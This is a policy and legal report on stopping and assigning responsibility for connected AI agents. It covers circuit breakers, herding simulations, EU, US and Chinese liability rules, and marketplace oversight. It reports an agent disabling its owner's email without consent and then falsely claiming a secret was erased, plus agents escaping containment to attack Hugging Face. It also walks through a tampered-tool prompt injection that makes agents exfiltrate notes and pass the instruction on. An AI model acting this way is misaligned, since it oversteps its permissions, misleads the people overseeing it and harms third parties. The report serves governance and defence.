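A halt can reach delegated work only if the system tracks every task that agents have passed on. Tomašev and colleagues call for such tracking, along with safe procedures for resuming work after a mistaken interruption. Current protocols don't provide the tracking, so an agent could stop while its helper carried on. Agents that expected a halt might also rush to finish before it, as traders may have done in China in 2016. Keeping the triggers secret would make such a rush harder to time.

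The design assumes that somebody built the market and controls access to it. *Virtual Agent Economies* distinguishes agent economies that people create intentionally from those that arise spontaneously. A spontaneous economy has no builder to install a circuit breaker. Even for intentional economies, the design is still an outline, with no numerical thresholds, set pause length or test results.

### Numbers from a simulation of investing

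The closest quantitative evidence comes from Kohli's simulation of AI-managed investments. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, chooses shares, checks the risk and trades. The simulation uses the real returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

Although the simulation contains many agents, their views are so similar that they amount to about two independent decision-makers. For a large population, the formula is

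effective number = 1 / {(1 − h) × [r + (1 − r) × H]}

Here h is the share of variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client, and r is the share of the remaining variation that all providers' models have in common. H measures how concentrated the providers are. It is the sum of their squared market shares, so it equals 1 if one provider has the whole market. Kohli uses h = 0.4, r = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which gives

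1 / {0.6 × [0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66]} = 2.0

Even with an unlimited number of equal providers (H = 0), the answer would rise only to 3.5, because the providers' models partly agree. The original value of H comes from general chatbot use, where one provider has 80.5% of the market, so it may not describe the market for investment agents.

Kohli then tested ways to reduce "tail liquidation", the rare, severe market falls that agents cause by selling together. Kohli measured it as the size of the five-day fall that agents' trading exceeds only 1% of the time.

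| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No detectable effect (+0.2%) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit agents to 10% of a day's trading volume once they pass 20% | −35% |
| Give agents different risk settings | −52% |
| The last three changes together | −63% |

More providers made no difference because similar views mostly lead agents to sell one company's shares and buy another's. A market-wide fall requires them to sell nearly everything at once, which their automatic risk rules make them do. Half the agents cut their holdings when the market becomes too volatile, and 30% halve their exposure after losing 15%. Agents with different settings reach those points at different times.

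Selling can also feed on itself. In the simplest version of the theory, if every 1% fall leads to enough selling to push prices down another 0.5%, the total fall is

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 1% / (1 − 0.5) = 2%

If each 1% fall in price leads to another 0.8% fall, an initial 1% fall grows to 5% in total. In the full simulation, larger sales have proportionately less effect on prices, so these chains of falls tend to die out.

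The breaker worked best as a backup to staggered trades and varied settings. Combined with them, it was active on 0.7% of days, or about two trading days a year, compared with 14.6%, or about 37 days a year, when used alone. A much tighter breaker used alone cut tail liquidation by 59%, but it was active on more than half of all days, which makes it closer to a permanent limit than an emergency measure.

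Having several providers helped when one of them failed. Kohli simulated a false, pessimistic signal that reached the clients of a single provider for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. So diversity can limit the reach of a bad component, even though it doesn't stop healthy agents from selling together.

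In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents with 10% of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. The three changes reduced this to 2.5 points, though the 95% interval runs from about zero to 5.2. The overall reduction in tail liquidation was more consistent, staying between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

However, all of those assumptions come from the same financial simulation, whose agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. It also leaves out investors who might notice the selling and buy, or sell first and make the fall worse. The result supports measures that keep agents from all acting at once, such as staggered timers. Moltbook instead had agents check in on a shared schedule. The 63% figure doesn't measure how well a breaker would stop a group of agents from hacking a company.

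### The Bank of England's warning

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same triggers. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

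Breeden was mainly concerned about the future. She said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks, such as research, although this could change quickly. Insurance Journal (2026) had reported in April that the Bank was testing for herding that could worsen a sell-off. The Bank had also rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI.

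*Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, should help fill one of the gaps in Kohli's simulation. It will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more similar or more different. It was still under way in June.

A switch that stopped only AI trading would need a reliable way to tell which orders came from agents. Existing market-wide halts avoid this problem because they stop everyone. Financial regulators could at least apply either kind of halt through exchanges they already supervise, but they have no such option for most of the tools that agents share.

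### One faulty tool, sixty organisations

Reid and colleagues give an example of how trouble could spread through a shared tool. To adapt it to the oak purchase, suppose D calculates delivery costs with a freight tool on a public server, and agents at sixty organisations use the same tool. An attacker then slips in an update that looks routine. The tool still returns correct prices, but its responses now also contain a hidden instruction to send a copy of the agent's working notes to an outside address.

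Some agents follow the instruction. Others include it in a summary that they pass to a partner's agent, which may then follow it too.

| Who acts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| A company that notices the odd traffic | Its own agents' calls to the tool | Calls from the other 59 organisations |
| The registry | New users finding the tool there | Calls from agents that already have the server's address |
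| The tool server's operator | Calls to the bad version | Instructions that agents have already saved or passed on |
| Issuers of exposed credentials | Access with the credentials they cancel | Access with credentials that nobody has reported |
| Each organisation further along | Its own agents' forwarding | Forwarding everywhere else |

The server's operator has the most power, since it can stop all sixty organisations' calls at once. But the operator may be asleep or be the attacker. Acting late also leaves more to clean up, because the instruction can keep spreading even without the tool.

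The arithmetic is the same as for chains of selling. If each affected organisation passes the instruction to 0.8 others on average before it cleans up, the total is

60 / (1 − 0.8) = 300 organisations

Of these, 240 were affected without using the tool, so they might not realise that a warning about it applies to them. If each organisation passes the instruction to more than one other, it will keep spreading until there are no organisations left to reach.

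Restoring the old version of the tool doesn't clear the agents' memories. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents that could still retrieve a withdrawn instruction. Even with a safeguard that refused dangerous commands, agents tried to use a dangerous decoy tool in 62 of 360 trials. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) warns that withdrawn permissions may also remain valid after an update to an MCP server. A complete rollback therefore has to cover the tool, the permissions and whatever the agents have stored.

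Victims can sometimes protect themselves without tracing the source of an attack. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion before it knew where the attack came from. Similarly, a company in the freight example could block the outside address without knowing which tool or agent was responsible, but this would protect only that company.

### The cost of a sudden stop

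Switching off the freight tool would also hurt people who depend on it. The furniture company could wait a day for its delivery costs, but a food distributor that uses the same tool to book refrigerated lorries might lose a day's stock. If the distributor's agents treat a missing price as zero, the shutdown could also cause new mistakes.

Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can usually stop safely by pressing a button, with an industrial plant, which has to be shut down in sequence. A shared tool can resemble the plant. If there is time, it would be safer to block the hidden instruction first, then move urgent users to a substitute, and only then shut the server down. An operator that doesn't know who depends on the tool can't plan this sequence.

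A halt can cut off more users than intended, as a case from June 2026 shows. Perez recounts that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, 19 days after the order, once it had trained a filter to block the bypass. Coordinating a restart across many companies would be much harder than in this case, where one company controlled both models.

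Restarting can take longer than the halt. Suppose the freight tool can handle 100 calls a second and normally receives 80. If it stops for two hours and every request waits, 576,000 calls build up. The server has room for only 20 extra calls a second, so it needs another eight hours to catch up. It will need even longer if agents send duplicate requests while they wait. Operators could let agents back in groups, with urgent work first, but somebody has to decide the order.

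### No one can halt every platform

If the freight tool's instruction reaches agents on several marketplaces, no single operator can stop it. Reid and colleagues say that the parts of a solution are well understood. Stock markets have circuit breakers, software registries can restore earlier versions, and computer emergency response teams already coordinate the response to cyberattacks. But agents lack a way to use these measures across platforms that have no common operator.

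Reid and colleagues say that, as of August 2026, no standards body had brought the operators together to build a circuit breaker. They also say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt. A marketplace might stop a real attack and still face claims from customers whose legitimate work it interrupted. A stock exchange that halts trading, by contrast, can point to a rule that its regulator approved.

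Operators also have a financial reason to wait for others to pause. Suppose there are ten marketplaces, and each pause costs the marketplace that makes it £100,000 and prevents £500,000 of damage, spread evenly across all ten. A marketplace that pauses alone pays £100,000 to save itself £50,000. If all ten pause, each pays £100,000 and avoids £500,000 of damage. All ten would gain from agreeing to pause together, but each would gain more by staying open while the other nine paused. A voluntary agreement would therefore need a way to penalise members that stayed open.

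Existing rules offer little guidance on halting AI systems. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when to restart.

A lack of legal authority may not be the main obstacle, though. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. For agentic systems that somebody could in principle have stopped, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means. Two language models classified the incidents, which cover many kinds of AI harm, so the results are only a rough guide to groups of agents. They suggest that a law giving somebody the power to halt agents would achieve little until operators had built the controls.

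Operators can put circuit breakers on their own agents without anyone else's permission. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how much it spends in total and how often it calls tools. They also recommend stripping tool outputs of anything that looks like an instruction.

If enough operators did so, they could contain some cascades without a general halt. Suppose each affected organisation would normally pass the freight tool's instruction to 1.5 others. If more than a third of organisations reliably removed such instructions, the average would fall below one and the spread would die out. If 60% did, each organisation affected at the start would lead to only 1.5 more in total, on average. Real filters miss some instructions, and the calculation assumes that careful organisations are spread evenly through the network, so the share needed is probably higher than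 a third.

Reid and colleagues argue that wide circuit breakers will be cheaper to build now, while open agent networks are still forming, than after many agents depend on those networks. Local limits are a sensible start, but they rely on operators that want to prevent harm. An operator that benefits from what a dangerous group of agents can do has little reason to limit its own agent.

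## Who is responsible under the law as it stands?

Under current law, each company is mostly responsible only for its own agent or model. None of the laws described below clearly requires anyone to look for a capability that appears only when separately run agents connect, or to stop a group of agents that has one. If such a group causes harm, victims can sue the people and companies behind the agents, but they generally have to show which of those defendants was careless, broke a contract or supplied a defective product.

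### Watching, stopping and paying

"Responsible" can refer to three duties, and a party can have one without the others: to watch for a dangerous capability, to stop it, and to pay for the harm it causes. In the oak purchase, C's operator could switch C off at any moment, but no rule requires it to find out what A does with C's tables. The furniture company has to pay for what A orders within its authority, but it can't stop E, which it has never heard of.

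A registry can delist a malicious tool, but it does not necessarily have a legal duty to do so. A victim who wants to sue the registry for leaving the tool up needs a law or contract that required it to act.

US stockbrokers have all three duties. They must check their clients' orders, block those that exceed set limits, and bear the cost when their own systems go wrong, as Knight Capital did in 2012. This works because every order passes through one firm that can read and refuse it, which is not true of a job that goes from A to C to E.

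Liability can encourage companies to monitor for harm and stop it, but only weakly if each company expects that nobody will be able to prove its part in the harm. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with testing. Everyone in a marketplace benefits when somebody tests how components behave together, but the tester bears the cost, so each company does best by running no such tests unless the law requires them.

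### The problem of many hands

A problem of many hands arises when several people act reasonably but together cause harm that none of them chose. This can happen even with a single agent. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise project materials and send an update. If a confidential document goes to the wrong people, the fault could lie in the vague request, the agent's plan, the plugin that fetched the files or the settings that let the agent send them.

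Even complete records may not show who is responsible for a failure. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an experiment, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in which AI systems examined tasks that teams of AI agents had failed. They identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time at best, and the step where the error occurred 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed over 30 hours to label the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

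Hu and colleagues try to make responsibility something a computer could calculate. They start with each party's contribution to a harm:

contribution = chance of the harm with the party's part − chance of the harm without it

A party is then responsible in proportion to its contribution, but only if it should reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, monitoring or compensation schemes.

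In a variant of the illegal timber example, the buyer innocently asks for a certain look, and A chooses the protected species and splits the work among three helpers. Suppose the import succeeds 80% of the time with all three helpers and never succeeds if any of them drops out, so each helper's contribution is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. But an operator whose agent only collected freight quotes could not have foreseen the smuggling, so its share of the responsibility is zero, as are the shares of the other two helpers' operators. Unless A's builder or operator should have foreseen the smuggling, the institutions are left with all of the responsibility, and no current law makes them pay.

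The formula has another difficulty in an open marketplace, where helpers are easy to replace. If A could have got the same quotes from fifty other agents, the import would still succeed 80% of the time without this helper, and the helper's contribution would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Hu and colleagues say to hold other conditions fixed "where meaningful", which leaves open whether A may look for a replacement when we imagine the helper absent, and therefore whether the helper caused everything or nothing.

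Courts have dealt with simpler versions of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose pellet had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court held that both were liable unless one could show that the shot wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas someone harmed by a group of agents may face a dozen operators who each took reasonable care.

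### Five candidates for blame

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when several people give them instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with OpenClaw agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and broad control of their own machines. Each agent had an owner, who configured it, and a provider, which supplied its model. Anyone else who talked to it was a non-owner.

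In one case, a non-owner asked an agent called Ash to protect a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its owner's email system without the owner's consent. Ash then reported that the secret was gone, although it was still recoverable.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault: the non-owner who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't set access controls, the developers who gave OpenClaw unrestricted access to the machine, or the provider whose training left the model open to this kind of pressure. They conclude that responsibility is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs".

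Ash can't be held liable, because it has no money and nobody can sue it. For the other four, it helps to consider each duty separately. The owner could most easily have prevented the damage by limiting Ash's permissions. The provider and OpenClaw's developers were better placed to discover the weakness, since it could affect many owners. A court could hold several of them liable.

Responsibility is harder to assign in another case, where a non-owner persuaded an agent to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the non-owner could edit at any time. Without being prompted, the agent then shared the link with a second agent, extending the attacker's influence to both. In a marketplace, the second agent's owner might never have heard of the attacker or the first agent's owner. The study was exploratory and its participants were looking for failures, so it can't show how often such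 failures happen.

### Does the group have a "provider" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Separate rules cover providers of general-purpose models. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for systems and models apply to them. The document describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

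Each of A, B, C and D therefore has a provider, most likely its builder. The group of four probably has none, because nobody developed it or put it on the market. A's builder comes closest to being its provider, since A chose the other three. If that company sold all four agents as a package, it would be the package's provider. But if A finds its partners in a registry while it works, A's builder may never learn which agents A used.

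For an oak purchase this makes little difference, because the Act's most demanding duties cover only high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as hiring, and safety components of certain products. Suppose the furniture company uses the same four agents to shortlist job applicants. B looks up candidates, C extracts details from their CVs, and D writes a program to score them.

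Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 would treat modules that jointly influence a high-risk decision as one system, so a company couldn't escape the rules by splitting a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts. Nugteren, who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, welcomes this but points out that it covers only configurations that serve a single high-risk purpose. It misses risks that emerge when agents under separate control interact and no configuration has such a purpose. Even for the shortlist, where the purpose is clear, someone would have to decide which company is the provider of the whole system.

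The Act's value-chain rules might supply an answer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. If A's builder sold it as a purchasing assistant, the furniture company would become A's provider by using it for hiring. The builder would then have to supply technical documents, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt A for high-risk uses. The furniture company would learn about A from these documents, but nothing about C, let alone E.

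The Commission planned to develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). Those guidelines would be the natural place to settle such questions.

Companies that supply tools to agents often have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a third-party tool supplier is usually neither a model provider nor a system provider, so the Act relies mainly on contracts between the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system. The operator of the freight tool in the earlier example could serve sixty organisations' agents with no duty under the Act to check what the tool sends them.

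*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is stricter about high-risk agents, concluding that they can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin by listing everything an agent does to the outside world. A's provider could list A's calls to C, but not what C does next. On this reading, a high-risk agent probably shouldn't work with strangers' agents.

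### What already applies, and what the EU has delayed

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moves the deadline to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the law gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a larger role.

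Once these duties apply, providers will have to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, including how they interact with other AI systems, and correct, disable or withdraw any that break the rules. Deployers will have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But Nugteren points out that each provider studies only the interactions its own system encounters, and no mechanism lets providers combine their findings. Incident reports will also be split, because providers of the most capable models report to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities.

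Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Commission explained them in *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, an agent that may deal with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, even when it is one of several agents on a job. If A emails a salesperson at a sawmill, the salesperson should learn both facts. An agent that talks only to other machines doesn't have to give this notice, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, so B, C and D could finish their work without giving it.

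Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have the duties most relevant to emergent capability under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also consider autonomy and tool use. These providers must assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to do this, and providers that follow it are presumed to comply.

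The code requires tests of models with tools and scaffolds attached, and it lists collusion with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. It also covers loss of control and cyberattacks, so it is relevant to events such as the July attack on Hugging Face. A provider that finds an unacceptable risk must hold the model back or add safeguards and assess it again.

These tests still cover a single provider's model. Nugteren argues that testing a model's tendency to collude can't reveal dynamics that exist only when models interact. The weaker model in a dangerous combination may also fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Training Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ by the usual estimate, less than a tenth of that, but Jones and colleagues combined it with Claude 3 Opus to write insecure programs that neither model could reliably write alone.

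Public authorities can sometimes stop an AI system themselves. Gardhouse and colleagues note that they can also ask third parties to restrict the interfaces that people and programs use to reach it. Using these powers against a group of agents would take expert staff. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025 for all its work, while METR had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents built on frontier models.

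Agent marketplaces and registries may count as hosting services under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (2022). If so, they risk liability when they know that a listing is illegal and don't act quickly. But the same law bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. To make marketplaces search for dangerous groups of agents, the EU would therefore have to define that duty narrowly or change the law.

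### Paying for defective software in the EU

The AI Act gives victims no right to sue, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) does, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable even without proof of carelessness. The manufacturer of a defective component can also be liable.

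Suppose a homeowner uses A, B, C and D to buy oak for a staircase. C copies a plank's thickness of 3 centimetres from a price list as "3". D's program reads this as inches, so it treats the planks as more than twice as thick as they are. The stairs collapse and injure the homeowner.

C's maker may reply that C copied the figure correctly, and D's maker may reply that the mistake was in the data. The directive helps the homeowner because a court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can expect to use with it. Missing units are a foreseeable problem for a program that calculates with other agents' data. If both products are defective, the homeowner can claim the full amount from either maker.

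A's maker would also be liable if C counted as a defective component of A. For that, C's connection to A must be within that maker's control, for example because the maker supplied or authorised it. A partner that A finds on its own in a registry may not qualify. In most cases, manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. A company whose agent caused harm only in an unusual combination may try to use this defence.

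The directive would not help the furniture company or Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim only for injury, certain property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally, not for purely financial losses. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it might not apply to the author of a free skill or tool.

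Businesses, and individuals with other kinds of loss, have to rely on contracts and national law. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so the directive's presumption of fault does not exist, even for a single agent. Hu and colleagues refer to this presumption and say it could not apply to a composition that no party made.

### Large developers in California and New York

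Unlike the AI Act, the main US state laws on advanced AI, in California and New York, base their stricter duties on the characteristics of the developer, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. This avoids having to decide in advance what an agent is for, but those duties don't cover small companies that build or run very capable agents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks (including those from using models internally), and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

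Neither law combines the training compute of separate models. If A, B, C and D ran on four models from different developers, each trained with 4 × 10²⁵ calculations, every model would fall below California's threshold, although their total of 1.6 × 10²⁶ would exceed it. A company that only builds or operates agents would have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable its agents became when connected.

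California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July attack injured nobody and grew out of a test, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

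At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Shapira and colleagues report that the initiative prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but they could make it easier to trace harm to an operator or to show that an operator fell short of normal practice.

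### California's suit against OpenAI

Older, general laws may apply more broadly than the new ones. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights.

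Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also alleges that it left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

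KQED points out that OpenAI told its models to hack but didn't tell them to break into another company's servers. Bonta's argument doesn't depend on such an instruction. If OpenAI could have predicted that poorly contained hacking agents would attack somebody, it matters less that nobody chose Hugging Face as the target.

OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. That may support its complaint that the suit is unfair, but it weakens any claim that the problem was unforeseeable.

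The penalties may be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The suit also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits and orders to change OpenAI's practices, which could matter much more to the company.

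Much of the case depends on facts that would not hold in an open marketplace. OpenAI made the models, owned the test environment and could have seen the warning signs. If about 700 different operators had each run one of the attacking agents, Bonta would have to show what each could have foreseen from its own agent's messages. An operator that had removed its agent's safeguards would still be exposed to liability, but a careful one might not be.

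Nugteren argues, however, that EU providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable as connected agents become standard practice. The same reasoning should apply in US courts, and the publicity around the July attack makes it harder for later operators to claim they didn't know of the risk.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) are more pessimistic about existing US law. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several helper agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave a lawful instruction, didn't know about the copying and couldn't supervise it. The developer can argue that its product has many legitimate uses. Mukherjee and Chang argue that connected agents turn such gaps in responsibility into an "accountability chasm".

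The example comes from copyright law, which often requires a deliberate act, knowledge or a right to supervise. Negligence can be easier for victims to prove because they don't need to show intent. A person who lets an agent spend money or run code without sensible limits may be liable for the kind of harm that those limits would have prevented. This helps victims when at least one operator was careless, but not when the harm came only from the combination of agents.

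### Singapore, China and the cyber-security agencies

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary, but organisations remain liable for their agents under Singapore's ordinary law. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access before they deploy it, make particular people accountable for it, and test and monitor it. Nugteren notes that the framework also identifies system-wide risks, where one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others.

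Singapore also convened the scientists and companies behind *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). They say that responsibility for agents' risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of these can ensure on its own that agents are safe. Their ten principles include traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. They consider practices for multi-agent systems to be among the least mature.

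Cyber-security agencies from several countries have published joint guidance on adopting agentic AI services. The guidance is advisory, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but a court might use it as evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

China has binding rules that come closer to a duty to stop. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), a company that offers such a service to the public must act when it discovers a user breaking the law with it. The company can restrict or suspend the service, and must keep records and report the matter. If C were such a service and its operator learned that a customer was smuggling timber, the operator would have to act. But the duty applies only once the operator discovers illegal activity, and a group's new capability may involve none until somebody uses it.

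China's planned identity system for agents mainly helps with the duty to pay, because it can link an agent to a legal person. He et al. add that helpers sharing a parent agent's MCP server inherit its link, so an operator couldn't avoid being identified by using helpers that A started through its own server. E would need its own link, because C hired it from a different operator.

### Existing duties, party by party

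The table covers the main duties described above. Contracts can add others. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028.

| Party | Duty to watch | Duty to stop | Duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | EU: assess and monitor its most capable models. California: large developers assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents | EU: reduce serious risks, which can mean withholding a model. No duty to halt other companies' agents | EU: individuals harmed by a defective model. Generally: victims of its carelessness |
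| Agent builder | EU: its own agent, if high-risk | EU: correct, disable or withdraw that agent | EU: individuals harmed by a defective agent. Generally: victims of its carelessness |
| Agent operator | EU: its own agent, if high-risk | EU: suspend a high-risk agent that seems dangerous. China: act against illegal use it discovers in a public service | Customers under contract, and victims of its carelessness |
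| Tool-server operator | Usually none | Usually none | Customers under contract. EU: individuals harmed by defective software it made |
| Marketplace or registry operator | No general duty | EU: act on listings it knows to be illegal, or risk liability | Possible if it ignores them |
| Protocol maintainer | None | None | Unlikely for publishing a standard |
| Principal | EU: a high-risk agent that it deploys | EU: suspend that agent if it seems dangerous | What its agent validly orders, and harm from its own carelessness |
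| The connected group | Nobody has this duty | Nobody has this duty | The group can't be sued, so victims must claim against its members' operators or others in this table |

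## Who should watch, and who should be able to stop it?

Nobody currently has the job of watching for a capability that spans several operators' agents. Various proposals would give the job to marketplace operators, model developers, the organisations that deploy agents, shared public infrastructure, a public authority, or insurers and others who hold money against future harm. None of these could do the whole job. A marketplace operator comes closest for work on its own platform, provided that a public authority can inspect and overrule it. There is no good candidate to watch agents that meet on the open internet.

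| Candidate | Can it see the composition? | Can it stop it? | Does it gain from doing so? | Can anyone hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator | Yes, on its own platform | Yes, on its own platform | Partly, since it loses fees when it expels members | Members can, under contract, and perhaps courts |
| Model developer | Only its own model's part | It can cut off customers, but not people running downloaded models | Partly, since it loses sales too | Regulators can, for the largest developers |
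| Deploying organisation | Only its agent's direct contacts | Only its own agent's part | Yes, if it might be the victim | Yes, for its own carelessness |
| Shared infrastructure | Identities and reports, if enough operators join | It can withdraw credentials | Everyone gains, but nobody gains enough to pay for it | Unclear, with many bodies involved |
| Public authority | Only what others record and hand over | Yes, within its own country | It has no fees to lose, but may face political pressure | Courts and legislatures can |
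| Insurer or deposit holder | Only what its customers reveal | No, but it can refuse cover or keep a deposit | Yes, for losses it would have to pay | Customers and insurance regulators can |

### Marketplaces that police their members

The best argument for relying on marketplace operators is that they write the rules and can change them without proving wrongdoing. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) gives the example of a prediction market, where agents bet on future events. If the agents all copy the earliest bets, the operator could delay publishing the totals or reward agents that bring different information. If agents on a platform for joint work form cliques that hoard information, the operator could redesign their communication channels.

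The weak point in relying on marketplaces is that they lose money when they expel agents. A marketplace that takes 2% of sales would lose £20,000 a year by expelling a group with £1 million in annual sales, while the people this protects may never have used the marketplace. Stock exchanges face a similar temptation, but a regulator approves their rules and can punish exchanges that don't enforce them. The comparison with exchanges therefore supports oversight by marketplaces only when a regulator backs it.

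Courts could also change the incentive. Mukherjee and Chang argue that letting agents interact without restriction or moderation is a decision about safety. Courts could then ask whether that decision was careless, as they might if a developer left out content filters. Platforms often have legal protection for what their users post, but Mukherjee and Chang think the free-speech reasons for that protection are much weaker when the "speakers" are agents.

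### A marketplace built for control

Two Google DeepMind teams with several members in common have described a marketplace designed for oversight from the start, in *Virtual Agent Economies*, and in the work of Tomašev and colleagues on the patchwork hypothesis. Combining the two, the oak purchase might go like this:

1. The furniture company proves its legal identity, and the marketplace links it to A's digital identifier. The link also covers any agents that A creates.
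2. D's operator registers D as a "code executor", and D gets access only to the tools and data that role needs.
3. B reaches outside websites through an approved gateway, and a person checks the order before it leaves the marketplace.
4. Each agent collects signed credentials for the jobs it completes. If C breaks the rules, the marketplace revokes its credentials and blocks it.
5. Before D takes on a high-risk job, its operator pays a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that D acted maliciously or negligently.
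6. Agents pay for costs they impose on others, for example by filling a shared database with near-copies of what is already there.

The marketplace could also have its own currency, so that a crash inside it would do less damage outside. Automated overseers would flag suspicious activity, other automated systems could freeze an account while they gathered evidence, and people would decide the hardest cases.

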